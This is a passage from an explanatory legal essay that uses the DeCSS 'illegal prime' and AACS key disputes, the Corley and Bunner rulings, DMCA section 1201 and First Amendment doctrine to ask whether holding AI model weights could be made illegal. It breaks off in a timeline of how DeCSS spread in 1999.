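# Can holding AI model weights be made illegal? The DeCSS and AACS key disputes and possession bans

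## Keys, weight files and the idea of an illegal number

During a dispute over film discs, critics of US copyright law gave the name "illegal numbers" to numbers that encode forbidden information. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 bars people from decrypting, bypassing or removing the digital locks on copyrighted works without the copyright owner's authority. It also bars trafficking in tools for doing so. Film companies used section 1201 against DeCSS, a 1999 program that removed the encryption from DVDs. In 2007 the body that licensed the encryption on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs invoked it against websites that posted a single key. Programmers objected that the law now forbade numbers, because programs and keys are both strings of ones and zeros on a computer.

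The weights of an AI model, the numbers it learns in training, are also a string of ones and zeros. Anyone with the file that stores them and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer. Some developers publish these files, which makes their models open-weight, while others keep them secret. Whether US law could make it an offence merely to hold such a file depends partly on how far the film disputes apply to model weights.

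### How a file is a number

A computer stores every file as a row of bytes. A byte is eight bits, each of them 0 or 1, and so has 256 possible values, from 0 to 255. Take a text file that contains only the word "Cat". In the standard character code, C is 67, a is 97 and t is 116, and the file looks like this:

01000011 01100001 01110100

Without the spaces, the 24 bits form one number in base two. To write it in ordinary decimal, treat each byte as a digit in base 256, just as the digits of 352 stand for hundreds, tens and units:

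67 × 256² + 97 × 256 + 116 = 4,415,860

The number can also be converted back into the text. Repeatedly dividing 4,415,860 by 256 gives the remainders 116, 97 and 67, which are the codes for the letters of "Cat" in reverse order. Recovering a file exactly also requires knowing its length, because a number doesn't preserve zeros at the front. The same method works for a film or a program, which just has more bytes.

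What the number means depends on the program that reads it and on what people are using it for. Image software commonly uses one byte each for red, green and blue, as the University of Waterloo teaches its first-year computing students, and read that way, 4,415,860 is a dull slate blue. It could also be the population of a city.

### What a key does and what weights do

Encryption scrambles data using a formula, which can be public, and a key, which must stay secret. One very simple formula compares the data with the key bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. With the key 90 (01011010), the letter C, stored as 67 (01000011), becomes 25 (00011001). Applying the same key to 25 gives 67 again, while a wrong key gives a different, useless number.

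Real schemes use far better formulas and longer keys. Each added bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. An 8-bit key has 256 possible values and a 20-bit key has 1,048,576 (Guadamuz González, 2002, *Trouble with Prime Numbers*). DVDs used 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion values. The HD DVD and Blu-ray system, AACS, used 128-bit keys, which allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The AACS key that spread in 2007 is therefore sixteen bytes long. It decrypts discs only with a suitable computer program, as the computer scientist Edward Felten noted at the time in Freedom to Tinker's *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key*.

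Weights are values in a fixed formula that turns an input into an output. A toy spam filter shows the idea. Suppose a programmer decides that the filter will score each message by the formula

score = a × (exclamation marks) + b × (past replies to this sender)

and will treat any score above zero as spam. The programmer does not choose a and b. A training procedure tries values on thousands of messages that people have already sorted, and adjusts them until the filter makes few mistakes. Say it settles on a = 2 and b = −5. A message with four exclamation marks from a stranger scores 8 and goes to the spam folder. The same message from someone the user has answered twice scores −2 and gets through. The weights are 2 and −5, and a file containing those two numbers is the weight file.

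A large language model works the same way, with billions of weights or more. Its software turns text into numbers. In each of many layers, it multiplies the numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes them through simple fixed functions. The output is a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The program that does this arithmetic is short, and for many models it is public. A capable model differs from a useless one of the same design almost entirely in its weights.

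A key and a weight file are both data that do nothing until a program uses them. A key gives access to a work that somebody else made and locked, while a weight file supplies most of the working model. A weight file is also many millions of times longer than a key.

### A prime number that unzips to DeCSS

In 2000 a federal court order barred the hacker magazine *2600* from posting DeCSS. The order covered "any computer program, file or device" that could decrypt DVDs and permit copying, according to the law-firm news service Out-Law. Programmers responded by putting the code on T-shirts and in haiku and images. Phil Carmody, an amateur hunter of large primes, explains in *Illegal Prime Number?* (2001) that he wanted to put the data somewhere "beyond the reach of the law", in a form that people would have a reason to publish regardless of what it encoded.

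His method used nothing new, as he says. He compressed the source code of DeCSS (the program as people write it) with the common tool gzip and read the compressed file as one large number, k. Gzip ignores bytes after the end of the compressed data, so he could add bytes without damaging the program. Adding one byte turns k into k × 256 + X, where X is the value of the new byte. He looked for an X that made the result prime. He estimated that about one candidate in 1,600 would be prime at this size. One byte has only 128 odd values, so the search was likely to fail, and it did. He then tried two bytes, which gave him 32,768 odd values, enough to expect about twenty primes. He found k × 256² + 2083, a prime of 1,401 digits.

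That number was too small for the mathematician Chris Caldwell's online archive of large primes, which accepted a number only if it was a record of some kind. Carmody therefore padded the file with zeros until the number was large enough, and arrived at k × 256²¹¹ + 99, which has 1,905 digits. It was then the tenth largest prime proved with a method called elliptic curve primality proving, which qualified it for the archive. Anyone who unzips it gets the DeCSS source code, which must be compiled before it will run. By September 2001 Carmody had also found a prime that was itself a runnable version of the program. Craig (2001), in *\*executable\* DeCSS prime*, announced it to a Harvard mailing list on the DVD cases.

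The news site Slashdot reported the first discovery under the headline *Illegal Prime Number Unzips to DeCSS*, and the name "illegal prime" remained in use. Caldwell (2001), in *48565...29443 (1401-digits)*, explained the reasoning that distributing the source code was illegal in the United States, "so surely that made this number" illegal too. PrimePages' *illegal prime* presents the same idea as a question.

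"Illegal number" is still a critics' phrase and not a legal category. Section 1201 lists technologies, products, services, devices and components, but not numbers. Guadamuz González, then a law lecturer at Edinburgh, reported in December 2002 that the film industry had brought no case over the prime or the other disguised versions. He thought a strict reading of the statute would cover posting the number, because it was just another representation of the code, but that this would not make the number anyone's protected property. He wrote that judges were very likely to reject a restriction on posting a number, but added a paragraph later that he would not be surprised by an order to take the numbers down.

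### Can anyone ban a number?

The argument behind the phrase "illegal number" is that numbers are mathematical facts that nobody made and nobody can abolish, so a law banning one makes no sense. Carmody held that source code is pure information and "cannot intrinsically be illegal", and added that his numbers would stay prime whether the film industry liked it or not. Felten gave the argument its best-known form during the AACS dispute, in Freedom to Tinker's *Why the 09ers Are So Upset*. He wrote that a film or a song at least has a creator with some claim to it, while an encryption key is an integer picked at random by a method designed to ensure that nothing about it is special. The AACS licensing body also had millions of other secret keys, so outsiders could not know which other integers it regarded as its own.

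Felten satirized this a week later in *You Can Own an Integer Too* (2007). His web page generated a random 128-bit integer for each visitor and offered to encrypt a copyrighted haiku with it. The integer could then be used to decrypt a copyrighted work without permission, which made it a circumvention device that the visitor "owned".

Readers objected at once. The blog post *Copyrighting "Numbers"* called Felten's point trivially true, since every copyright claim on a digital work is a claim on a number or a set of numbers. If being a number were a defence, it would protect a pirated film too. Commenters under Felten's posts mentioned bank card and social security numbers, which are shorter than an AACS key and which few people want strangers to publish. Others pointed out that the licensing body was objecting to websites supplying a circumvention tool and had never claimed to own the integer.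 One commenter argued that innocent use was very unlikely. Even if a million 128-bit numbers were off limits, the chance of hitting one by accident would be, by the commenter's rough figures, one in 10³³. In practice, then, a person who writes down such a key has copied it from somewhere, and the wrong lies in identifying it as a key.

*What Colour are your bits?* (Skala, 2004), an essay by the computer scientist Matthew Skala, explains why programmers and lawyers talk past each other on this. Skala uses "Colour" for facts about a file that are not in the file, such as who made it, what it was copied from and whether the holder had permission. Computer scientists regard two identical files as the same file, and no test can tell them apart. But "the law sees Colour", Skala writes, so the files can differ completely to a lawyer if one person wrote the text and another pasted it.

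His main example is Monolith, a program that combined a copyrighted file with a public one, using the same bit-by-bit comparison as the toy cipher above. Its designers suggested that the output was free of copyright because it looked like random noise. Skala replies that the law is concerned with where the output actually came from, which was the copyrighted file, even though a random number generator could have produced the same bits. For the same reason, being prime gives the Carmody numbers no legal protection. Carmody made them from DeCSS, and people shared them because they contained it.

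Skala does not think that a file's origin always decides whether it is legal. He notes that many people want the legality of child sexual abuse images to depend only on what the picture shows, however it was produced, while he would want it to matter whether a real child was involved. The same choice arises with weights. A law could forbid holding weights stolen from a developer, which would make the thief's copy unlawful but not the developer's identical copy. Nobody could tell the two apart by inspecting the file alone. Or a law could forbid holding any weights that give serious help in building a biological weapon, whoever trained them, and an inspector could at least try to check that by running the model.

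The reply to the critics shows that a weight file is not exempt from the law just because it is a number. It gives no reason to think that any particular ban is wise or constitutional, and it does not answer one of Felten's complaints. He argued that publishing the key had almost no effect on piracy, because there were easier ways to get the same films. Courts do weigh such claims about harm when a law restricts speech.

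### Possession, trafficking and free speech

Popular accounts often confuse possession with trafficking. O'Neill (2016), in *This number is illegal, and you could get in trouble*, told readers that it was illegal to "possess, publish, or use" a DVD-cracking prime. The Daily Dot, which ran the story, later added that the consequences of possessing the number were unclear. Possession means holding a thing, whether or not the holder uses or shares it, and a possession ban punishes holding alone. Trafficking, in section 1201, means making, importing, offering, providing or otherwise dealing in a circumvention tool. A person who downloaded DeCSS but never ran it or passed it on would possess it, arguably without trafficking in it.

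Legislators can explicitly ban possession. A 2002 British draft, which Guadamuz González reprints, would have banned possessing circumvention devices, but only in the course of a business, and it gave a defence to anyone who neither knew nor had reason to believe that the device was for circumvention.

In the United States, such laws must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. If a law doesn't affect speech, courts review it leniently. If it restricts speech, the test depends on the government's reason for restricting it. A content-neutral law, such as a limit on noise at night, is one the government can justify without reference to what the speech says. It faces intermediate scrutiny, which means the government must show a substantial interest and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A law that singles out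 speech for what it says faces strict scrutiny. Few laws pass this test, which requires the government to pursue a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

Prior restraint is a separate problem. The term covers court orders and licensing rules that stop speech before publication rather than punish it afterwards. Courts apply a strong presumption against it. Requiring developers to get a government permit before posting weights would raise this problem, provided that posting weights counts as speech.

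Five questions can test a claim that a law makes weights illegal. Which act does the law punish: training the model, copying the file, sharing it, running it, or possessing it? Does the law's wording cover a weight file, or only something narrower, such as a tool for breaking a digital lock? What must the holder know about the file's origin or capabilities? Does the law restrict speech, and if so, which level of scrutiny applies? How would anyone enforce it against a file that people can copy in private and store in another country?

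## What the federal DeCSS case decided

In January 2000 eight film studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of the magazine *2600*, for sharing DeCSS, which he had posted on the magazine's website and linked to on other sites. The studios did not accuse him of decrypting films or ask the court to stop him keeping a copy of the program. After a six-day trial, Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled for the studios in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000). Corley appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and lost in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001). Both opinions concern sharing, so they bear on a possession ban mainly through their reasoning about code and free speech.

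### How CSS and DeCSS worked

The studios were wary of selling films in digital form because digital films can be copied repeatedly without losing quality. In 1996 they adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS), an encryption system that the electronics companies Matsushita and Toshiba had presented to them. CSS uses a scrambling algorithm and a set of keys, some stored on the disc and others, called player keys, stored in each licensed DVD player. A player needs both the algorithm and the keys to show the film.

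The Second Circuit described the keys as strings of 0's and 1's that "serve as values for the mathematical formula". That description would also fit the weights of an AI model, but the decision did not depend on it. The judges used it only to explain the technology, and they were ruling on DeCSS, a complete program, not on a key by itself.

Manufacturers received the player keys under licence. They paid an administrative fee of one million yen (about $9,200 at the time) for each category of licence and promised to keep the keys secret. They also agreed not to build players with a digital output that people could use for copying.

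In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, got around these controls with two people he had met online under pseudonyms. They reverse engineered a licensed Windows player, working out from the finished product how it operated, and obtained the algorithm and the player keys. Johansen used both to write DeCSS. A user inserted a DVD, started the program and chose where to save the film, and DeCSS wrote an unencrypted copy to the hard drive. The studios' expert decrypted *Sleepless in Seattle* this way in 20 to 45 minutes.

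The copy was about 4.3 to 6 gigabytes. The free program DivX could shrink it to about 650 megabytes, small enough for a recordable CD, but the expert then spent 10 to 20 hours getting the sound and picture back in sync. He also traded a copy of *Sleepless in Seattle* for one of *The Matrix* with a stranger he found in a chat room. The exchange took about six hours.

Johansen testified that he had wanted to build a DVD player for the Linux operating system, which had no licensed player at the time. Kaplan did not believe this was Johansen's only purpose, partly because DeCSS ran on Windows. The Second Circuit, however, wrote that the record suggested he was trying to develop a Linux player. His purpose did not affect Corley's case, because the studios had sued over what Corley did with the program.

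Johansen put only the object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs, on his website. Other people soon published versions in source code. In November 1999 Corley posted an article about the cracking of CSS, with both kinds of code at the end and links to other sites that offered DeCSS. He testified that his readers expected to see the evidence, and that leaving the code out would have been like "printing a story about a picture and not printing the picture".

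Kaplan issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, on 20 January 2000. Corley took the code down but kept adding links, and by July he had nearly five hundred. He called this "electronic civil disobedience" and urged readers around the world to post their own copies.

### What section 1201 forbids

Section 1201 contains three prohibitions, which differ in the act they forbid and the kind of lock they protect. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12* sets them out in full.

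| Provision | Forbidden act | Kind of lock |
|---|---|---|
| 1201(a)(1) | Circumventing the lock | One that controls access to a copyrighted work |
| 1201(a)(2) | Trafficking in a tool for circumventing it | One that controls access to a copyrighted work |
| 1201(b)(1) | Trafficking in a tool for circumventing it | One that protects a copyright owner's rights, for example by preventing copying |

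The studios relied mainly on section 1201(a)(2). Under it, nobody may "manufacture, import, offer to the public, provide, or otherwise traffic in" a tool that meets any one of three tests:

- **Primary design.** Its makers designed or produced it primarily to circumvent an access control.
- **Limited other use.** It has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from circumvention.
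- **Marketing.** The person who traffics in it, or someone working with that person, markets it for circumvention, and the trafficker knows that people will use it that way.

Under this provision, circumventing a lock means defeating it without the copyright owner's authority. A lock "effectively controls access" if it ordinarily requires a user to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. A CSS key is information of this kind.

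Congress added exceptions for libraries, encryption research, security testing, and reverse engineering that makes programs work together. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress may also exempt users of particular classes of works. The Librarian's exemptions apply only to the ban on circumvention, so someone allowed to break a lock may still have no lawful supplier of the tool.

Anyone injured by a violation may sue. The court may issue an injunction, but not a prior restraint on protected speech. It may also award damages of $200 to $2,500 for each device, offer or act of circumvention, and order the destruction of any device or product involved in the violation that the violator still has. Criminal penalties apply only to violations committed willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The maximum for a first offence is five years in prison and a $500,000 fine.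 Someone who gives a tool away and gains nothing from it can therefore be sued but not convicted under this statute.

### Why posting DeCSS broke the law

Kaplan found the statutory question easy. Corley's lawyers argued that some members of Congress had thought the law would cover physical "black boxes" and not code, but Kaplan replied that Congress had written "any technology". Johansen and Corley both admitted that DeCSS existed solely to decrypt CSS, so it met the statute's tests of being designed primarily for circumvention and having only limited other use. The Second Circuit added in a footnote that Corley would also have met the marketing test, because he had promoted DeCSS for copying DVDs.

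The defence also argued that CSS was too weak to count as an effective access control, since it used a 40-bit key and a teenager had broken it. Kaplan answered that an access control is effective under the statute if it controls access in ordinary use, even if an expert can easily defeat it. The defence's reading would limit the law's protection to access controls that nobody could break, which need it least.

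Corley also argued that people who buy a DVD have the copyright owner's authority to watch it. The Second Circuit replied that permission to view a film does not include permission to decrypt it. He could not rely on fair use, the rule that allows limited copying for purposes such as criticism and teaching, because it is a defence to copyright infringement and the studios had not sued him for infringement. In 1984 the Supreme Court had protected the makers of video recorders because their machines had substantial lawful uses, but Kaplan held that such uses do not make a circumvention tool legal. The statutory exceptions for reverse engineering and encryption research did not apply because Corley had done neither. He had copied DeCSS from someone else's website.

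Kaplan defined the verbs that mattered to the case. To offer a thing is to hold it out for consideration, to provide it is to make it available, and to traffic in it is to deal in it, which requires knowing what it is. A person therefore breaks the rule by presenting a circumvention technology or making it available, knowing its nature, "for the purpose of allowing others to acquire it". This definition requires someone who might receive the tool. Kaplan did not define "manufacture" or "import", the two listed acts that a person could do alone.

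### When code counts as speech

On appeal, Corley mainly argued that code is speech and deserves full First Amendment protection, and that section 1201 therefore had to pass strict scrutiny. Both courts accepted that code can be speech but disagreed with him about how much protection it should receive.

The Second Circuit first held that being hard to read does not exclude object code from constitutional protection. It reasoned that a novel written in object code, with ones and zeros for each letter, would be protected just as if it were in English. Few people could read it, but the court said the same is true of a work in Sanskrit. The judges also noted undisputed evidence that experienced programmers can and often do read object code.

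Most programs are instructions to a machine, but the Second Circuit reasoned that instructions are speech if they convey information to a human being. It pointed out that a recipe is still speech even though the cook needs an oven. Programmers learn from one another's code and use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use notes. Earlier federal rulings in *Bernstein* and *Junger* had reached similar conclusions about encryption software.

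The law professor Orin Kerr had objected that this reasoning protects too much. He argued that all code conveys information about itself, but so does a padlock, since handing one to somebody is a good way to show how it works. The Second Circuit replied that code is different because it uses a notation that people can understand. It accepted that the First Amendment would then cover many programs, perhaps most. This reply is harder to extend to weights, because people can read the numbers in a weight file but usually cannot tell from them what the model will do.

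The judges also had to address *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000), a recent decision of their own court that seemed to go the other way. The case concerned Recurrence, a program that told its users when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers advertised it as automatic and told customers to "follow the signals with no second-guessing". A federal regulator charged them with failing to register as trading advisers, and they replied that the program's output was protected speech. The court rejected this defense. It held that the signals, as the sellers marketed them, were meant to produce action "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient", so a customer who obeyed them was merely a link between the program and the market.

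But the *Vartuli* court accepted that some customers might treat the signals as information to weigh, in which case the signals might well be speech. It therefore sent the injunction back to the trial court to narrow it to automatic trading systems. It also warned that the First Amendment can cover orders and instructions.

In Corley's case the Second Circuit confined the earlier ruling to software sold to users who were meant to follow its instructions mechanically. The First Amendment never protects a programmer's communication with a computer, but it sometimes protects communication with a user. The earlier case had not considered communication between programmers, which was the use that gave DeCSS a claim to protection. Under this approach, a court cannot classify a file just by inspecting it, because the file's status depends partly on who receives it and for what purpose.

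### Why the law was content-neutral

The injunction would probably have failed strict scrutiny, so Corley needed the courts to treat a ban on DeCSS like a ban on a book. They refused because code also makes a machine do something. Kaplan wrote that code is no more purely expressive than "the assassination of a political figure is purely a political statement".

Supporters of Corley replied that a program does nothing until a person runs it, and is "as passive as a cake recipe". The Second Circuit distinguished DeCSS from a recipe or blueprint, which achieves nothing until someone understands it, makes decisions and acts. It reasoned that DeCSS can decrypt a DVD after one click by a person who understands none of the code. The judges therefore treated code as a mixture of speech and function.

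The Second Circuit then considered which of these elements the law targeted. Whether a rule is content-neutral depends on the government's purpose, which here was to stop people from getting past digital locks. That purpose did not depend on what a programmer might learn from reading DeCSS, and the injunction would have applied even if a reader could learn nothing from it. The court concluded that the ban was content-neutral.

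Corley objected that the ban singled out the topic of how to circumvent CSS. The judges responded by comparing DeCSS to a skeleton key. They wrote that the government could ban trafficking in keys that open jail cells, even if some of the keys had a slogan on them. The slogan would be speech, but the government would be banning the keys because they open cells. Kaplan had mentioned possession, but only in a similar analogy. He wrote that "laws prohibiting the possession of burglar tools" exist to prevent burglary, not to stop people from expressing themselves by collecting tools.

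In DeCSS, the lines that a programmer might want to study are the same lines that decrypt the film, so banning the tool also bans the text. The skeleton-key comparison makes the problem look simpler than it is, because a slogan on a key can be filed off and the key will still open the door.

David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, showed at the trial that source code, object code and an English description of the algorithm can all convey the same ideas. He argued that it was irrational to ban the code but not the description. Kaplan found the demonstration convincing but concluded that, if the forms are equivalent, the order might be too narrow rather than too broad. He had limited the order to code because the studios had asked for nothing more, and he left open whether a court could also ban a plain-language description.

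### Harm, evidence and worldwide copying

The Second Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny. It found that the government had a substantial interest in preventing unauthorized access to encrypted works, and that this interest was unrelated to suppressing ideas. The court then had to decide whether the ban restricted substantially more speech than necessary.

The Second Circuit accepted that Congress could have punished only the people who used DeCSS unlawfully and left publishers alone, but said that a content-neutral rule need not be the least restrictive one. Corley had suggested no way to stop instant worldwide distribution of the program that would have restricted speech less. Some of his supporters proposed machines that allow a single copy but no copies of that copy, as Congress had required for digital audio tape. The judges replied that the defence had offered no evidence that this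 would work for films on the internet.

The speed of copying was central to both opinions. Lee Tien, a lawyer who later worked on Corley's appeal, had argued that courts skip a step when they judge a program by what it can do, because a program harms nobody until someone chooses to run it. Kaplan answered by comparing two kinds of epidemic. Authorities can end an outbreak caused by a poisoned well by closing the well, but finding the first patient does little to stop a disease that spreads from person to person. He likened a pirate's printing press to the well, because the authorities can seize it, and DeCSS to the contagious disease, because everyone who receives it can pass on a perfect copy. He concluded that the only rational assumption was that people would use the program once it was distributed. The Second Circuit quoted this argument at length but omitted the comparison to epidemics.

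The evidence of actual piracy was weaker. The studios conceded that they had no direct evidence that any particular person had decrypted a film with DeCSS and sent it over the internet. Kaplan relied instead on the expert's chat-room trade, an investigator's downloads of between five and ten films that came from DVDs, and a surge in online advertisements for pirated films after DeCSS appeared. Defence experts testified that pirates could copy an encrypted disc bit for bit without DeCSS. The Second Circuit admitted that the record left it largely unclear how CSS prevented copying at all. It still upheld the order because nobody had refuted the finding that decrypted films were much easier to compress and send.

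Kaplan also held that the studios had to show only a threat of injury, since the statute allows injunctions to prevent violations. He compared posting DeCSS to printing a bank vault's combination in a national newspaper. The bank must change the lock even if no reader ever tries the combination. A court that applied this reasoning to model weights might uphold a ban on publishing them before anyone had proved a case of misuse.

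By the time of the trial, hundreds of sites offered DeCSS, and Corley argued that an order against one of them was pointless. The objection troubled Kaplan, but he thought accepting it would reward defendants who persuaded others to break the law too. He wrote that a court may stop someone from burning a pasture even when a wildfire is already approaching it. On appeal, the Second Circuit declined to follow *Bunner*, a California decision from a few weeks earlier that had ruled against a preliminary injunction over the same program on free-speech grounds.

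Kaplan also rejected the argument that the injunction was an unlawful prior restraint. The leading cases involved news and political debate, whereas he considered the expressive part of DeCSS minimal. Also, the main danger of a prior restraint is that it may suppress lawful speech before anyone has properly examined it, and this injunction followed a full trial. That second reason would not support a rule requiring developers to get official approval before posting weights.

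### The separate test for links

A link shows readers where something is and also takes them there. Kaplan therefore applied the same standard to links as to code, but he thought the question was closer for links. He reasoned that if DeCSS were on the *Los Angeles Times* website, it would be wrong to punish everyone who linked to the newspaper. People might stop linking for fear of what a site contained, and readers would lose access to the site's lawful material.

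He borrowed a solution from libel law, which protects the press by requiring public officials to prove that a publisher knew a statement was false or seriously doubted it. Before a court may ban or penalize a link, the party suing must prove three things by clear and convincing evidence:

- the people responsible for the link know that the forbidden material is on the other site;
- they know that it is circumvention technology that nobody may lawfully offer;
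- they create or keep the link in order to spread it.

Corley met all three conditions. Before linking to the other sites, he checked that they carried DeCSS or something that looked like it, and he advertised the links as a way to get DeCSS.

The Second Circuit upheld the ban on links but did not decide whether the First Amendment requires so strict a test. It rejected Corley's claim that the studios had to prove he intended to cause harm. Corley also argued that a court could not ban a link, just as it could not stop a newspaper from printing the address of a shop that sold obscene books. The judges replied that the authorities can act against a bookshop before it has sold much, whereas a link gives people worldwide immediate access to DeCSS. They acknowledged that upholding the order would impair some communication and that striking it down would permit some unlawful decryption, and they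 left that choice to Congress.

### What the injunction barred

The terms are in Kaplan's amended final judgment in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000). They apply to Corley, his company, their staff and lawyers, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them after receiving notice of the order. These people may not:

- post DeCSS on any website;
- manufacture, import, offer to the public, provide or otherwise traffic in DeCSS in any other way;
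- do any of these things with another technology that meets one of the three statutory tests, whether it defeats CSS or some other lock that the studios adopt;
- knowingly link their website to one that contains DeCSS, or knowingly maintain such a link, in order to spread the program.

The list does not include holding a copy. Kaplan did not order Corley to delete his copies or hand them over, even though the statute lets judges order the destruction of a device or product involved in a violation. The order did not stop him from running DeCSS on his own discs either. A separate provision, Section 1201(a)(1), forbids that, but Congress had delayed it for two years, so it took effect only in October 2000, after the judgment.

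Kaplan's original judgment of 17 August 2000 contained the same prohibitions as the amended one, but declared only the posting of DeCSS illegal. The amended judgment, dated 19 August in Leagle's copy, also declared the links illegal.

The order bars specific acts but defines DeCSS broadly, to include any program, file or device that does the same job. This definition covers later programs that share no code with Johansen's. It might even cover a file that contains only keys, although Kaplan did not have to decide this.

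### What other courts must follow

A court's holding is the ruling it needed to reach to decide the case. Anything else it wrote is dictum, which does not bind later courts. In Corley's case, the Second Circuit held that applying the trafficking ban to his posting of DeCSS, and to his deliberate links to it, did not violate the First Amendment. That holding binds federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and normally later panels of the same appeals court. Federal courts elsewhere and state courts may find the reasoning persuasive but are free to reject it. The trial court's opinion does not bind other judges, and the Supreme Court never heard the case.

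The remarks about keys to jail cells, burglar tools and obscene books are dicta. So is anything a reader might infer about possession, because neither court had to rule on it. The statement that code can be speech is harder to classify. The Second Circuit relied on it when choosing the level of scrutiny, but the studios would also have won if the judges had decided that code was not speech, so a later court that wanted to avoid the statement could call it dictum.

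The judges discouraged broad readings. The Second Circuit wrote that it was considering the status of code only as far as the appeal required. Kaplan called his decision "a very narrow holding". He limited it to programs that circumvent access controls on copyrighted digital works, where there is no other practical way to prevent infringement by people who use the programs, and where the government's motive is to prevent what the programs do, not to suppress any message they convey.

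Kaplan gave an example of a program that would fall outside these limits, one designed to teach users a particular view of evolution or creationism. It would be functional, as DeCSS is, but a ban might be based on the message the program delivered to the student, which would make the ban content-based. A language model can deliver messages on almost any subject, and a law that banned its weights because of the opinions it expresses would resemble the ban in Kaplan's example. The government would have a stronger argument from the DeCSS precedent if the law covered only weights that let a model break into computers, and if the government could show that no other practical measure would prevent the break-ins.

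## What happened when the secret was already public: Bunner and the AACS key

Corley lost in New York even though hundreds of other sites already carried DeCSS, because section 1201 forbids offering a circumvention tool whether or not others offer it too. Trade-secret law, by contrast, protects information only while it stays secret, so a defendant may win by showing that everyone who wanted it already had it. The body that licensed CSS used this law in California against a man who had reposted DeCSS, and its case failed. In 2007 the body that licensed AACS used section 1201 to try to stop people posting a key, and no court ruled on its claim.

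### The trade-secret case against Andrew Bunner

The DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA) was the only body that licensed CSS. On 27 December 1999, a few weeks before the studios sued Corley, it sued the operators of every website it could identify that carried or linked to DeCSS. One defendant, Andrew Bunner, was a part-time Linux user who had learned of the program from Slashdot discussions in late October. He posted it to help other Linux users play DVDs, and said he had no reason to think it contained anyone's trade secrets.

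In California, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because it is not generally known, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A person misappropriates the secret by acquiring, disclosing or using it while knowing, or having reason to know, that somebody obtained it by improper means. Improper means include theft, bribery and breaking a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering alone.

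DVD CCA therefore had to prove that the CSS algorithm and player keys were secret, that Johansen had obtained them improperly, that DeCSS disclosed them, and that Bunner knew or had reason to know where they came from. It tried to show that Johansen had acted improperly by pointing to a ban on reverse engineering in the licence for the player software, made by a company called Xing. Bunner could be liable without having signed anything or broken into anything himself.

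The statute's first verb, "acquiring", matters for model weights because downloading a secret while knowing it was stolen can itself be a civil wrong, even if the person never publishes or uses it. This is closer to a possession ban than anything in section 1201, although the wrong is getting the secret, not continuing to hold it.

DVD CCA did not test how far that rule goes. It sought no damages, and the preliminary injunction it won on 21 January 2000 barred the defendants only from posting, disclosing or distributing DeCSS, the CSS keys and algorithms, and information derived from them. The trial judge, William Elfving, refused to ban links because he thought a ban would be too broad and burdensome. He granted the injunction even though he knew DeCSS was already online, reasoning that if posting a secret destroyed its legal protection, thieves would post what they had taken "as quickly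 as possible and as widely as possible".

### The 2003 ruling on free speech

Only Bunner appealed. In 2001 an appeals court threw out the injunction as a prior restraint on "pure speech". The Second Circuit declined to follow that decision in Corley's case, and the Supreme Court of California reversed it in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003). Without examining the evidence, the majority assumed that the trial judge had been right about everything, including that CSS was still secret, and asked only whether free-speech law would forbid the injunction anyway.

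Like the Second Circuit, the majority accepted that code can be speech and treated the restriction as content-neutral, but for a different reason. The New York restriction was meant to stop what DeCSS did to digital locks, while the California one was meant to protect property. The trial judge had singled out Bunner's posting because DVD CCA had kept the information secret and profited from doing so, not because he disliked its subject or message. A legislature could use the same reasoning to defend a ban on sharing weights stolen from a developer, because the ban would depend on the file's origin and not on what the model outputs.

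A content-neutral injunction must meet a slightly stricter test than a statute. It may burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest. The majority held that this injunction passed because a trade secret is property that disclosure destroys, and only a ban on disclosure can preserve it. It compared Bunner to a person who buys stolen goods with notice of the true owner's claim.

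Bunner relied on *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), in which the US Supreme Court protected people who had broadcast and published an illegally recorded telephone call. They had not made the recording, but they had reason to know it was unlawful. The California majority replied that the call concerned union negotiations that had drawn heavy press coverage, whereas the CSS secrets conveyed only technical details about how some companies protected their property. It reasoned that Bunner could take part in the debate about DVD encryption without publishing those secrets. *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (Eaton-Salners, 2004), a law review note, argues that the court took too narrow a view and that DeCSS was itself a matter of public concern. The same dispute would arise over leaked weights if researchers wanted to use them to check a developer's public claims about safety.

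The majority also held that the injunction was not a prior restraint, because it was content-neutral and responded to earlier unlawful conduct. Justice Carlos Moreno agreed that courts may sometimes stop people from publishing trade secrets but objected to this part of the reasoning. Because a preliminary injunction comes before trial, he would have required the plaintiff to show first that it was likely to win, and to show substantially more if the secret involved a matter of public concern.

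Moreno thought DVD CCA's claim was "patently without merit" and wanted to end the case at once. He asked how information could count as readily available if a computer magazine printed it, but not if numerous websites carried it. The majority instead called its decision "quite limited" and sent the case back to the appeals court to examine the evidence. In October 2003 the Supreme Court of California deleted an erroneous statement that Bunner's site was among those that had ignored demands to remove DeCSS.

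### The 2004 ruling that the secret was gone

In January 2004, DVD CCA dropped the suit and asked the appeals court to dismiss the appeal. Eaton-Salners infers that it considered its case too weak to spend more money on, and notes that a Norwegian appeals court had upheld Johansen's acquittal on criminal charges less than a month earlier. The judges decided the appeal anyway because the same question could come up again and escape review in the same way.

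The result was the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004). Because the injunction restricted speech, the judges examined the record for themselves and did not defer to Elfving. It showed how quickly the secret had spread:

| Date in 1999 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Slashdot users discuss the fact that somebody has reverse engineered CSS |
| 6 October | DeCSS appears online as object code |
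| About 25 October | The source code follows |
| Early November | Online news magazines report that anyone can download the program |
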